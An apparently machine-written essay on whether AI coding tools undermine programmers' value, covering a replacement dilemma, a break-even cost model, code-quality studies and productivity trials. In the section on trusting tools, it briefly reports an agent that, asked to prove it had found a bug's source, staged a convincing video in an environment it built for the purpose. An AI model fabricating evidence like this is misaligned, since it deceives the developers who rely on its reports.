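# AI coding tools and the value of programmers' work: the replacement dilemma and its weak points

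## The argument in steps, and the terms it uses

AI coding tools are programs that write, change and test software on request. They run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code to generate similar text and code. Within a few years, the tools have gone from completing single lines of code to carrying out whole tasks. In February, Munis (2026) reported in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* that Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, had not edited a line of code by hand since November, though he still checked what the tool wrote.

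What this does to the value of programmers' work is a matter of dispute, and one gloomy answer takes the form of a dilemma:

1. Either a programmer has to check everything a coding tool produces, or the employer can trust the output.
2. If a programmer has to check everything, the tool saves nothing, because checking takes as long as writing would have.
3. If the employer can trust the output, the employer needs no programmer.
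4. So programmers gain only from tools at a middle capability level, good enough to speed them up and still bad enough to need them, and their work keeps its value only if progress stops there.

Premise 2 is the first horn of the dilemma and premise 3 is the second. Premise 4 requires a capability plateau, meaning a lasting halt in model improvement.

The full argument is a reconstruction. Programmers and executives have published each step, usually one at a time, and some who assert one step would reject the next. Read strictly, the steps do not fit together, because if tools that need checking save nothing and tools that need no checking replace the programmer, there is no level in between at which anybody gains. A looser version is more plausible. In it, the checking cost, meaning the time and money it takes to establish that code is acceptable, cancels the whole saving when a tool makes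 errors often, cancels less of it as errors become rarer, and finally disappears along with the programmer's job. Premises 2 and 3 then describe the two ends of a scale, and people disagree about how wide the range between them is and how long the tools will stay in it.

### The tools and the work

AI coding tools differ mainly in when a person can look at the code. Autocomplete suggests the next lines while a developer types. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) traces it from Deep TabNine in 2019 and GitHub Copilot in 2021; developers accept a suggestion, adapt it and run it, so they check the code a few lines at a time.

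An interactive agent edits files and runs code on request while a person watches and steers. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines its core as a language model running in a loop, with access to tools, towards a given goal. The model opens files, changes them, runs the project's tests, reads the failures and tries again. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the developer's role as moving from driver to reviewer.

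An autonomous agent takes a whole task, works alone and returns finished code for review. Often it is the same software on a different setting, since a trusting user can tell the program to accept every action the model proposes. Developers tried this in 2023 with AutoGPT and similar projects, which already had the loop but ran on models too weak to sustain it. On SWE-bench, a test of real problem reports from open-source projects, the best model of that time solved 1.96% of the tasks. By contrast, the most extreme account of current practice in *Vibe Coding* (2026) comes from the developer Peter Steinberger, who has described running about a hundred agents at once on a single codebase without stopping to read what they write.

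Writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Estimates of its share range from 9% to 61% of working time, according to a literature survey cited in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. The rest falls into several stages. Specifying means finding out what the software should do, usually from people who haven't fully decided. In *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, fffej describes asking a colleague to put a case study on the web, only to find that the colleague had published the request email itself as a downloadable file. Designing means choosing the parts of a system and how they fit together, and sometimes noticing needs that nobody mentioned. ezyang (2026) gives the example of telemetry, code that reports usage back to the developer, which is absurd in an offline calculator but sensible in a corporate tool. A senior engineer can judge this without being told.

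Reviewing means reading a change before it joins the main codebase, which catches mistakes and keeps the team familiar with its system. Testing means running the software on many inputs to find one that breaks it. Both can miss bugs; fffej recalls a binary search, a routine every computing student learns, that shipped to millions of developers with a bug that went unnoticed for nine years. Maintaining covers everything after release, such as repairing faults, updating the components the program depends on and adapting it when the business changes. The stages overlap, and a programmer may do all of them in an afternoon.

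### Who holds which premise

The security-software company StrongDM takes the trusting half of premise 1 literally. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its technology chief, McCarthy (2026), says that humans must neither write nor review code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) places the company at the top of a five-level scale by Dan Shapiro, who calls that level the "dark factory" after plants where robots work with the lights off. The programmer Glyph (2025) takes the opposite view in *The Futzing Fraction*, holding that any task of consequence needs the involvement of an expert who could have done it without the tool.

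"Trust" here can mean taking the code on faith or relying on tests to check it. Nobody at McCarthy's company reads the code, but people still write specifications and test scenarios, and the agents keep working until the code passes. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, defends a similar method from experience at a small processor company. About 1,000 machines there generated and ran tests around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Nobody reviewed code by default, and fewer than one serious bug a year reached users. Luu has a low opinion of the models' honesty. One agent, told to prove that it had found the source of a bug, produced a convincing video of the fault in an artificial environment it had built for the purpose. Luu's answer is heavier automatic testing, an option that premise 1 leaves out between reading everything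 and taking the output on faith.

Programmers voice premise 2 more often than any other. One, quoted by tptacek on the forum Hacker News, reported needing at least as long to review someone else's code as to write it. tptacek, who had read code for security holes for many years, found that roughly right, but added that simple, tedious code does not need such careful reading. A web developer makes the same case in *Let's talk about LLMs*, using an example from a blog post by the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale. If the tool writes in 3 minutes what used to take 30, the programmer either spends the other 27 reviewing it or passes it unread to a colleague, whose review still takes five hours. The complaint goes back to the early chatbots. In *AI Does Not Help Programmers*, Meyer describes asking ChatGPT in 2023 about a faulty binary search and getting a correction with a new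 fault in it. Meyer concluded that a sloppy assistant is of little use for serious work because a program has to be right.

Some writers accept that checking is difficult but don't draw that conclusion. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, is enthusiastic about agents but concedes that review used to keep pace only because senior people could read code faster than juniors could write it, and that this is no longer true. *How to tackle unreliability of coding assistants* asks why anyone would use an unreliable assistant at all, which is the first horn of the dilemma, and answers that people learn with practice when to rely on one. Glyph, a firm sceptic, expresses the problem as a formula with a break-even point, which means an unreliable tool could still be worth using.

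The computer scientist Matt Welsh gave premise 3 its best-known form in an early 2023 article that compared programmers to dinosaurs waiting for the meteor. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, a later piece in Communications of the ACM, notes that Welsh now directs AI systems at the software company Palantir. Cherny expected the title "software engineer" to start going away by the end of 2026, and thought that within a year or two it would not matter whether the people building software understood its principles. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* disagrees. It divides the work into deciding, executing and delivering, and maintains that even instant, perfect execution would change little. Vredenburgh and Wong (2026), in *Will AI replace coders*, object to inferring what will happen to work from what a model can do. The coders in the interviews they describe feared becoming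 "babysitters" who approve a machine's output, and losing their standing as experts, even where they kept formal control over their work.

On premise 4, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares software with chess, where a player with a computer could for a time beat any computer alone (Axios, *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley*, 2026). He thinks software is now in that phase, and that it may be "very brief", perhaps a few years. Akita's *RANT* (2026) argues that AI has reached a plateau. It says that developers have run out of resources for ever larger models, that each increase brings less than the last, and that the technology will stay at the top of its S-curve until some other invention replaces it. Amodei and Akita could both accept the conditional in premise 4, but they disagree about whether progress will halt.

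Amodei has since described a way out that does not require a halt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quotes him as saying in May that if AI does 90% of a job, people move to the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. On this view, the middle level is not narrow, because it lasts as long as people still do some useful part of the work. Lichtenberg also points out that Amodei, as chief executive of a company selling the technology, has reasons to prefer this gentler account.

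### Four meanings of value

Premise 3 is about jobs and premise 4 is about "value", which is vaguer. The value of labour can mean hourly pay, the number of jobs, the wage bill (workers multiplied by average pay), or the worth of a given skill, and these need not rise or fall together. Suppose a region employs 100 programmers at $50 an hour. Of that, $25 is what any office worker there would earn, $15 is for skill at writing code by hand, and $10 is for skill at specifying and checking. Suppose coding agents then make software cheaper, and customers order much more of it.

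| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 100 | 150 |
| Hourly pay | $50 | $40 |
| Wage bill, per hour worked by everyone | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Worth of writing code by hand, per hour | $15 | $0 |
| Worth of specifying and checking, per hour | $10 | $15 |

The table can support either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading. Jobs are up by half and the wage bill by a fifth, but each programmer earns a fifth less and the price of one skill has fallen to zero.

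Writers on the subject often address only one of the rows. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reckons that if tools make programmers ten times as productive while the opportunities for software grow twentyfold, the world needs twice as many programmers. This is a claim about jobs, not pay. Tom MacWright, in a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, worried that programming might drift from a skilled trade to an unskilled one and be paid accordingly. Beck, in *programming deflation*, focuses on skills. He expects writing code to become like typing while value moves to judging what to build and how the pieces fit, and he declines to predict whether there will be more programmers or fewer. US statistics already show a divergence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts programmers, who roughly speaking only write code, separately from software engineers, whose work covers more of the stages. The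 programmers' occupation has been shrinking, and it pays much less than software engineering.

### Earlier forecasts of the end of programming

People have announced the end of programming many times. COBOL, a business language from around 1960, read somewhat like English so that managers could write their own programs. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, raised similar hopes. In the 1980s and 1990s, vendors promised that business users would describe what they wanted and the computer would generate the code. After the web arrived, people who could not program built their own sites with "no-code" tools such as WordPress. Successful sites grew more complicated, and O'Reilly notes that demand for programmers grew with them. The number of programmers in the US has risen from almost none around 1950 to millions. fffej argues that every forecaster mistook typing code, the visible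 part of the work, for the whole job.

The historical record is good evidence that easier programming need not mean fewer programmers, but it is much weaker evidence about premise 3. COBOL and its successors changed the language programmers used, but programmers still had to work out exact instructions, run the program and find the faults. An AI agent does part of that work too, so the earlier cases cannot show what happens when a tool does most or all of the job. Cheaper production has also not protected workers in every industry. Mechanisation greatly reduced farm employment because people eat a fairly fixed amount however cheap food becomes, and it is an open question whether demand for software has a similar limit. Amodei adds that AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did, which leaves less time for new demand to appear and for workers to retrain.

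The premises therefore have to be checked against present evidence. Premises 1 and 2 depend on how often a tool can fail before it stops paying for itself, and on how much faster programmers work with one. What models can finish alone bears on the half of premise 1 about trusting the tools, and any slowing in their progress bears on the plateau in premise 4. Even if the code is flawless, premise 3 can fail because other stages of the work hold output back, because buyers want so much more software that employers keep hiring, or because people are still worth paying after models can do the entire job. Figures on employment and pay test the conclusion most directly, though the effects may differ for beginners and experienced programmers.

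## When a coding tool that makes mistakes is worth using

According to premise 2, checking code takes as long as writing it. Whether this is true depends on the task, and simple arithmetic shows which features of the task matter.

### The break-even calculation

A programmer can write code by hand, have the tool write it and check the result, or have the tool write it and ship the result unread. Which option is cheapest depends on six quantities. The table gives example values of each for an imaginary one-hour task.

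| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W | time to write the code by hand | 60 minutes |
| g | time to instruct the tool | 5 minutes |
| v | time to check the output | 15 minutes |
| p | chance that the output is acceptable | varies |
| q | chance that bad output passes the check | 0.1 |
| D | cost of a defect that ships, in working time | 600 minutes |

Writing by hand costs W. Checked use costs g + v every time, and with probability 1 − p the output is bad. The programmer then either catches the problem and writes the code by hand after all, or misses it and pays for the defect later. The average cost of checked use is therefore

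g + v + (1 − p)[(1 − q)W + qD]

and the average cost of unchecked use is

g + (1 − p)D.

With the example values, checked use takes an average of 20 + 114(1 − p) minutes, which is less than the 60 minutes of hand-writing once p passes about 65%. Unchecked use takes an average of 5 + 600(1 − p) minutes and is faster than checked use only when p passes about 97%. Between 65% and 97%, the middle capability level for this task, the programmer does best by using the tool and reading what it writes. With checking, even a tool that gets one task in four wrong cuts the average time from 60 minutes to about 49.

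Taken literally, Premise 2 means v is at least 55 minutes, so using the tool and checking its output is never worthwhile, however good the model is. The premise is therefore a claim about the size of v, and also about q, since a quick check is worth little if it misses a lot.

The stakes matter just as much. Suppose the code handles payments, and a defect costs 6,000 minutes, or a hundred hours, to put right. Checked use then needs p above about 94%, and unchecked use beats it only above about 99.7%. At the other extreme, take a throwaway script whose failure costs only the hour it would have taken to write by hand. Checking has no point there, because running the script reveals the failure at no extra cost, and unchecked use beats hand-writing as soon as p exceeds about 8%. Here is what the same model, right 90% of the time, costs on all three tasks, in minutes:

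| Cost of a shipped defect | By hand | Tool, checked | Tool, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 26 | **11** |
| 600 | 60 | **31** | 65 |
| 6,000 | **60** | 85 | 605 |

The same model is above the middle level on the script, within it on the ordinary task and below it on the payment code. Premise 4 is about tools stopping at a level in between, which implies that each tool has only one level. If progress stopped, programmers would hand some tasks over entirely, check the tool's output on others and not use it for the rest.

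The formula understates the tool's value by assuming that bad output is worthless and the programmer starts again. The Thoughtworks memo *How to tackle unreliability of coding assistants* estimated in 2023 that GitHub Copilot got a programmer 40–80% of the way in roughly half of all situations. If repairing bad output takes half as long as writing from scratch, the lower threshold in the first example falls from 65% to 54%. The formula also overstates the tool's value by treating p as known. A programmer has to guess p before starting, and a bad guess wastes at least g + v.

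### Why checking can be quicker than writing, and when it isn't

Recognising a right answer often takes less work than finding one. A programmer quoted in the same memo's examples asked a chatbot how to show collapsible data on a web page, and it named an HTML element the programmer didn't know. Putting the element in a file and opening it in a browser quickly showed whether the answer was right. Some checks are automatic. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, rejects code that passes text where a function expects a number, and existing tests can show within minutes whether a change has broken something that worked before. A programmer can check a simple marketing website by looking at the page, as tomassetti.me's *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* acknowledges in an otherwise pessimistic account.

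The pessimistic part of the essay describes a "review cliff". Twenty lines of instructions can produce five thousand lines of code, which take little more time to generate than a short program but far longer to understand. In the essay's example, a system holds parsed documents in memory, and a programmer asks an agent to keep the 100 most used ones there and move the rest to disk. Even if the code compiles and passes its tests, the reviewer still has to work out whether the agent chose sensibly which documents to remove from memory, and whether it made the program faster or just moved the delay somewhere harder to see. Tests help less when the same tool wrote them, because a misunderstanding of the request will appear in both the code and the tests.

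Some errors can't be spotted without knowledge that the code doesn't contain. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude reviewed functions with planted bugs. It caught all five textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, on every run. Detection rates for errors that broke a convention of a particular trade ranged from 0% to 100%. One function estimated interest rates between two known points using the wrong method for its field. In all five runs, the model flagged the function's assumption that its data were sorted but accepted the method as correct. A human reviewer without a background in finance would probably have missed the error too.

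A program can also work in a demonstration and still have faults. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) lists several: outdated packages, a server and a web page that no longer used the same data format, and a fix that silently disabled the checks on user input. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught them. One participant decided against a careful review because the tool's summary sounded confident. Demonstrations generally don't reveal security flaws, since an insecure program works normally until somebody attacks it.

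Design faults take longest to appear. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) sorts an experienced developer's corrections of AI tools by how long the problem would have taken to surface. Code that doesn't run wastes some of the developer's time before the change is even saved. A brute-force fix, such as giving a process more memory without asking why it needed so much, causes trouble for colleagues within days or weeks. Duplicated or needlessly complicated code may cause no trouble for months, and the developer's twenty-odd years of experience mattered most for these faults. In *Some thoughts on LLM coding* on blog.dave.tf, the blogger describes building a small web application piece by piece with an AI tool and ending up with six functions that did nearly the same job in slightly different ways. Rewriting them by hand took under an hour and left a tenth of the code. Each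 function looked fine alone, so reviewing them one at a time would not have found the fault, and v for that kind of error is the time to review the whole program, every time.

Having another model do the checking would cut v sharply if it worked. *The Specification as Quality Gate* suggests that it works where the error is visible in the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study of expert developers in which AI-written reviews led them to notice more low-severity problems, but did not help them find more high-severity ones or save them time. It also cites a study of 4,335 proposed changes in industry, where developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant.

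*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes that teams measure the "verification tax", which is the cost of tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. It predicts that this ratio will vary between projects and kinds of task. It also warns against lowering the ratio for its own sake, because the easiest way to do that is to skip tests. In the formula, skipping tests would reduce v but make q worse.

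### How AI-written code turns out in practice

Timed trials are the best evidence on W, g and v. Evidence on p and D comes from following code after the tool has written it. The most detailed record is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. The developers had installed a program that logs each session and records whether a person or the agent wrote each line.

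Developers committed 59.4% of the code the agents produced, meaning they saved it to the project. They deleted about 30% of it. In the first release of the data, in April 2026, the committed share was 44.3%, but that release covered 205 projects and the September one covered 707, so the rise may partly reflect different people doing different work.

The 59.4% figure counts lines, so it can't be read as the value of p or used to conclude that agents fall short of the 65% threshold. A programmer may cut a third of the lines from output that was basically right, or commit every line of output that was basically wrong. The sample is also biased in the agents' favor. All the developers are volunteers working in public, about 16% of the sessions come from the logging company's own project, and the data exclude sessions in which someone gave up on the agent's work altogether.

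The sessions show that instructing an agent is seldom a single five-minute job. Users interrupted or objected after half of their prompts, while Claude Code, the most used agent, stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

Baumann and colleagues also ran a scanner for known dangerous patterns over each commit. Commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the lines, 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing, and 0.12 where people wrote everything. The median session in which the agent wrote everything also cost about three times as much money and took twice as long per committed line as shared work. These results fit the idea of a middle range in which supervision is worthwhile, though the comparison is loose. Developers may leave the agent to write everything on different sorts of project. The categories also don't record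 who read the code, and users objected about as often in the all-agent sessions as in the others.

In a larger study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's signature, in 6,299 projects, and ran automatic checks on the code before and after each one. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about one and a half security problems for each one they removed. Of the problems the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

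One of the bugs illustrates D. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, an agent added a line that used an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer removed it 42 days later.

Liu and colleagues have no human-written commits for comparison, so their figures can't show whether people would have done better. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents rebuild ten standard Linux programs from the user manuals alone, then fed random input to both the new versions and the established human-written ones until something crashed or hung. They found 19 distinct failures in the human-written programs and 5 in the AI-written ones.

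This was a favourable setting because the manuals gave the agents an unusually complete specification, the researchers settled every ambiguous point themselves, and the agents went through repeated rounds of testing and repair. Even so, after the agents found one place where the program `less` failed to release a file, they needed further rounds to find four more. Testing with random input also finds crashes but not wrong answers. The AI-written version of `dash`, a program for running commands, avoided one crash because it rejects a construction that the original tries to process. By contrast, Shafique and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which agents added features to existing code. The best agent's changes were both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time.

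Still, the result shows that the break-even formula leaves out defects in hand-written code. Suppose that 2% of hand-written versions of the payment code contain a 6,000-minute defect. Writing by hand then takes 180 minutes on average instead of 60, and the threshold for checked use falls from 94% to 79%. Comparing an error-prone tool with a faultless programmer makes the first horn of the dilemma look stronger than it is, especially when the stakes are high.

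The evidence on upkeep is thinner and mixed. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals, in which one group wrote code with or without AI assistants and other developers later extended it without AI. The later developers were not significantly slower or worse when they inherited AI-assisted code, though the tasks were short and the tools were those of the time. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a study of 807 projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor, in which the code became more complex and stayed that way. The two findings are compatible if problems arise as many changes accumulate, as they did with the blogger's six functions.

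### When the code is mostly right and attention slips

So far q has stayed at 0.1 whatever the value of p. The strongest defence of the first horn is that q rises with p. A reviewer who finds a fault in every third piece of code has good reason to read closely, but after fifty clean pieces in a row the same reviewer starts to skim. On this view, worse checking by the programmer cancels the model's gains in accuracy. People who stop writing code may also become worse at judging it, which would push q up further.

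blog.dave.tf adds a reason to think that skimming is more dangerous with a model than with a colleague. Reviewers skim the work of people they know, and reasonably so, because a colleague who gets the outline right has usually got the details right too and remembers past corrections. A model produces code that looks right in outline whether or not the details are, and the developer has to repeat the corrections in the next session.

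The best measurements of how often people miss rare problems come from outside programming. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of the scans they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them read the same 100 scans in one session, knowing it was a study, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too, but radiologists reading scans for real patients had, if anything, more reason to be careful. In a laboratory experiment with simulated airport baggage, cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

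For code, the evidence is suggestive at best. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents in public projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, and changes waited much longer for a decision. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply growing lenient.

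Yu and colleagues take the fall in comments as a sign that reviewers had stopped looking closely. But reviewers also comment less when there is less to complain about, and all four agents they compared received updates that year. Without a record of which changes were faulty, the data can't separate a rise in q from a rise in p.

If code reviewers were as fallible as the radiologists in ordinary work, q would be 0.3. The table shows the thresholds for that value and for a worse case in which half of all bad output gets through.

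| Chance that bad output passes the check | Middle range, 600-minute defect | Middle range, 6,000-minute defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% to 97% | 94% to 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 82% to 96% | 97.8% to 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 88% to 94% | 98.7% to 99.5% |

As reviewers miss more errors, the range in which checked use is worthwhile shrinks from both ends. Checked use needs a better model to be worthwhile, and it gives way to unchecked use sooner because the check is less useful. A better model can even leave the programmer worse off. Suppose p rises from 90% to 95% and q rises from 0.1 to 0.3 as the reviewer relaxes. The number of bad pieces of code that ship rises from 10 in every 1,000 tasks to 15. The average time stays at about 31 minutes for the ordinary task but rises from 85 to 112 minutes for the payment code.

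This is a serious argument, but it has a limit. If q reaches about 0.7, the middle range disappears, and as the tool improves a programmer should go straight from writing everything by hand to checking nothing. The dilemma in its strict form would then be correct, but the radiologists' q was 0.3, well below that level. Even if a reviewer would catch nothing, the programmer can skip the check, and unchecked use beats writing by hand once the tool's accuracy exceeds about 91% on the ordinary task and 99.1% on the payment code. Lapses of attention therefore raise the accuracy at which a tool becomes worth using, but not beyond those figures.

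The radiologists' figure may be too low for design errors, which can take the longest to show up. A reviewer is unlikely to notice that the sixth version of a function should have been merged with the other five, so q for these errors could be well above 0.7. On the other hand, q could be lower for other errors because an agent that is right 90% of the time produces bad code in one task out of ten, far more often than cancer appears in routine screening, and a test suite runs the same checks every time.

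Lapses are also hard to cure by telling people to concentrate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including forcing a delay before the answer and showing searchers the parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. In the paper's own experiments, where one display in ten held a target, people found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra displays with known targets and pointed out the target after each answer. Airports already do this with images of fictitious weapons. The gain went mainly to targets that resembled the planted ones, so a company that planted crashes in its agents' code would mainly improve its reviewers' ability to find crashes.

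The other remedy is a second reader, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting cases did no better than adding one. If two readers each miss 30% of bad output and their misses are independent, they both miss the same 9% of it. Checking time doubles to 30 minutes, but the threshold for the payment code falls from 97.8% to 95.8%. Real misses aren't fully independent, since some faults are hard for everybody. But all six readers in the later session found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in their daily work.

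## How much faster programmers work with the tools

The break-even calculation compares the time needed to write code by hand with the time needed to instruct the tool and check its output. Researchers rarely time these steps separately, but they can measure the net result with a randomised trial, which randomly assigns the tool to programmers or tasks. If programmers chose for themselves, the keen ones and those with easy work would adopt the tool first, and researchers would mistake the effects of enthusiasm and easy work for the effect of the tool.

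### Trials of autocomplete

The best-known early result is also the most favourable. Peng and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and asked them all to write the same JavaScript program, a server that answers requests for web pages. Those with GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, took 56% less time than those without it. The estimate was imprecise, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, of 21% to 89%. The task also suited the tool, because it was short and involved no existing code.

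*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, pools three experiments that tested Copilot in the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a third large, anonymous company. According to MIT Sloan, a random group got Copilot and the rest did without it for seven months at Microsoft and four months at Accenture. The third company gave Copilot to everybody over two months, in random order, so some teams had it up to six weeks before others. InfoQ (2024) dates the experiments to 2022 and 2023, when Copilot ran on a version of GPT-3.5.

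Developers who used the tool completed 26% more tasks a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 6% and 46%. Thomas (2026), in the German blog post *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, points out that only Microsoft's result was statistically significant on its own.

Thomas also describes two smaller trials. In summer 2024 Google gave 96 of its engineers the same task; those with AI tools averaged 96 minutes and the others 114, a saving of 16%, again with a wide interval. Another large software company followed 106 developers for three weeks and found no measurable difference in the time they spent or the changes they submitted. *Echoes of AI* reports another experiment. In its first stage, participants added a feature to a small web application, and those with an assistant took a median of 31% less time.

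### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) challenged this picture. It reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, from open-source projects they already worked on. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the AI editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

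Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers forecast 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they estimated that it had taken about 80 minutes, but the measured time was 119.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists likely reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code generations and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code. The agent was weak by later standards, and developers used it interactively.

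In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

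METR doesn't trust these numbers much because a growing share of developers liked the tools too much to take part. They refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

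Most of a tool's effect can go unmeasured if developers withhold a few tasks from a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. An agent shortens seven of them to 57 minutes each and the other three to 15. This cuts the total from 600 minutes to 444, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds the three tasks with the largest gains, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

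For this reason METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound. Lower pay may also have contributed to the refusals, since the first trial had offered $150 an hour. METR also had trouble timing the work, because some developers did something unrelated while an agent ran and couldn't say how long either job had taken. It is now considering running shorter, better-paid experiments, giving every developer the same tasks, and randomising by developer instead of by task.

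It is hard to judge how much of the time saving METR's experiment missed. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a saving of about 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, but the gains on those tasks were still modest. The tasks nobody would submit may well have been the extreme ones. One developer told METR of avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would take 20 by hand.

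### Trials with agents in 2026

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a trial published in July 2026, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. One group worked with an agent that edited their code. The other group had to write the program themselves, with a chatbot that answered syntax questions with no more than five lines of generic code. Students with the agent finished sooner, and their websites met more of the requirements.

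All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their own website with only the chatbot. The agent group did little better, and among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. They also scored much lower on questions about their own code. A trial that ended after the first task would have shown the agent's benefit but not these drawbacks. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and students building a small game from scratch are very different from METR's maintainers.

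Results can be poor on specialised work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes an industry comparison in which two developers attempted each of six tasks with an agent and two without. On the first day, the developers finished 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit with the agent and 9 of 12 without it. The team lead also rated the agent-assisted solutions worse on four of the six tasks. In a comparison this small, one developer's bad day could affect the results a lot.

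The longest trial involved social scientists, many of whom write code to analyse data. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company gave 400 of them access to Claude Code and compared them with a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not post or submit more papers. Six months is short for academic publishing, so the result is better evidence of how readily people start projects than of how fast they finish them. Anthropic, which sells the tool, avoided METR's recruitment problem by choosing researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents, so the result covers late adopters but not the keenest users.

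*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026) registers a much larger Stanford trial that could settle more. It ran in August at an Indian IT services company, with 6,806 employees assigned to no AI, a weaker set of models or a stronger one. Participants had two sessions of three and a half hours to add features to an internal application whose code had never been online. In one session they got exact specifications, and in the other they worked out the same requirements by interviewing a non-technical colleague. Hidden tests scored their work. The registry entry contains the design but no results.

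The researchers removed every task that the strongest model solved at its first attempt. That makes sense for studying what people add, but it limits the study to tasks at the middle capability level. When results arrive, the measured benefit will leave out the tasks on which an employer could save the most.

### Why the estimates differ

The trials that timed or counted professional programmers' work gave these results:

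| Participants and work | Tools | Result with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, one small new program | Autocomplete, 2023 trial | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| 4,867 developers at three firms, their usual work | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | 26% more tasks a week | 6% to 46% more |
| 96 Google engineers, one set task | Google's tools, 2024 | 16% less time | wide |
| 16 open-source developers, their own projects | Cursor, early 2025 | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
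| 10 of the same developers, their own projects | Agents, late 2025 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 other open-source developers, their own projects | Agents, late 2025 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

Newer tools did not bring steadily larger savings, mostly because the people and the work changed along with the tools.

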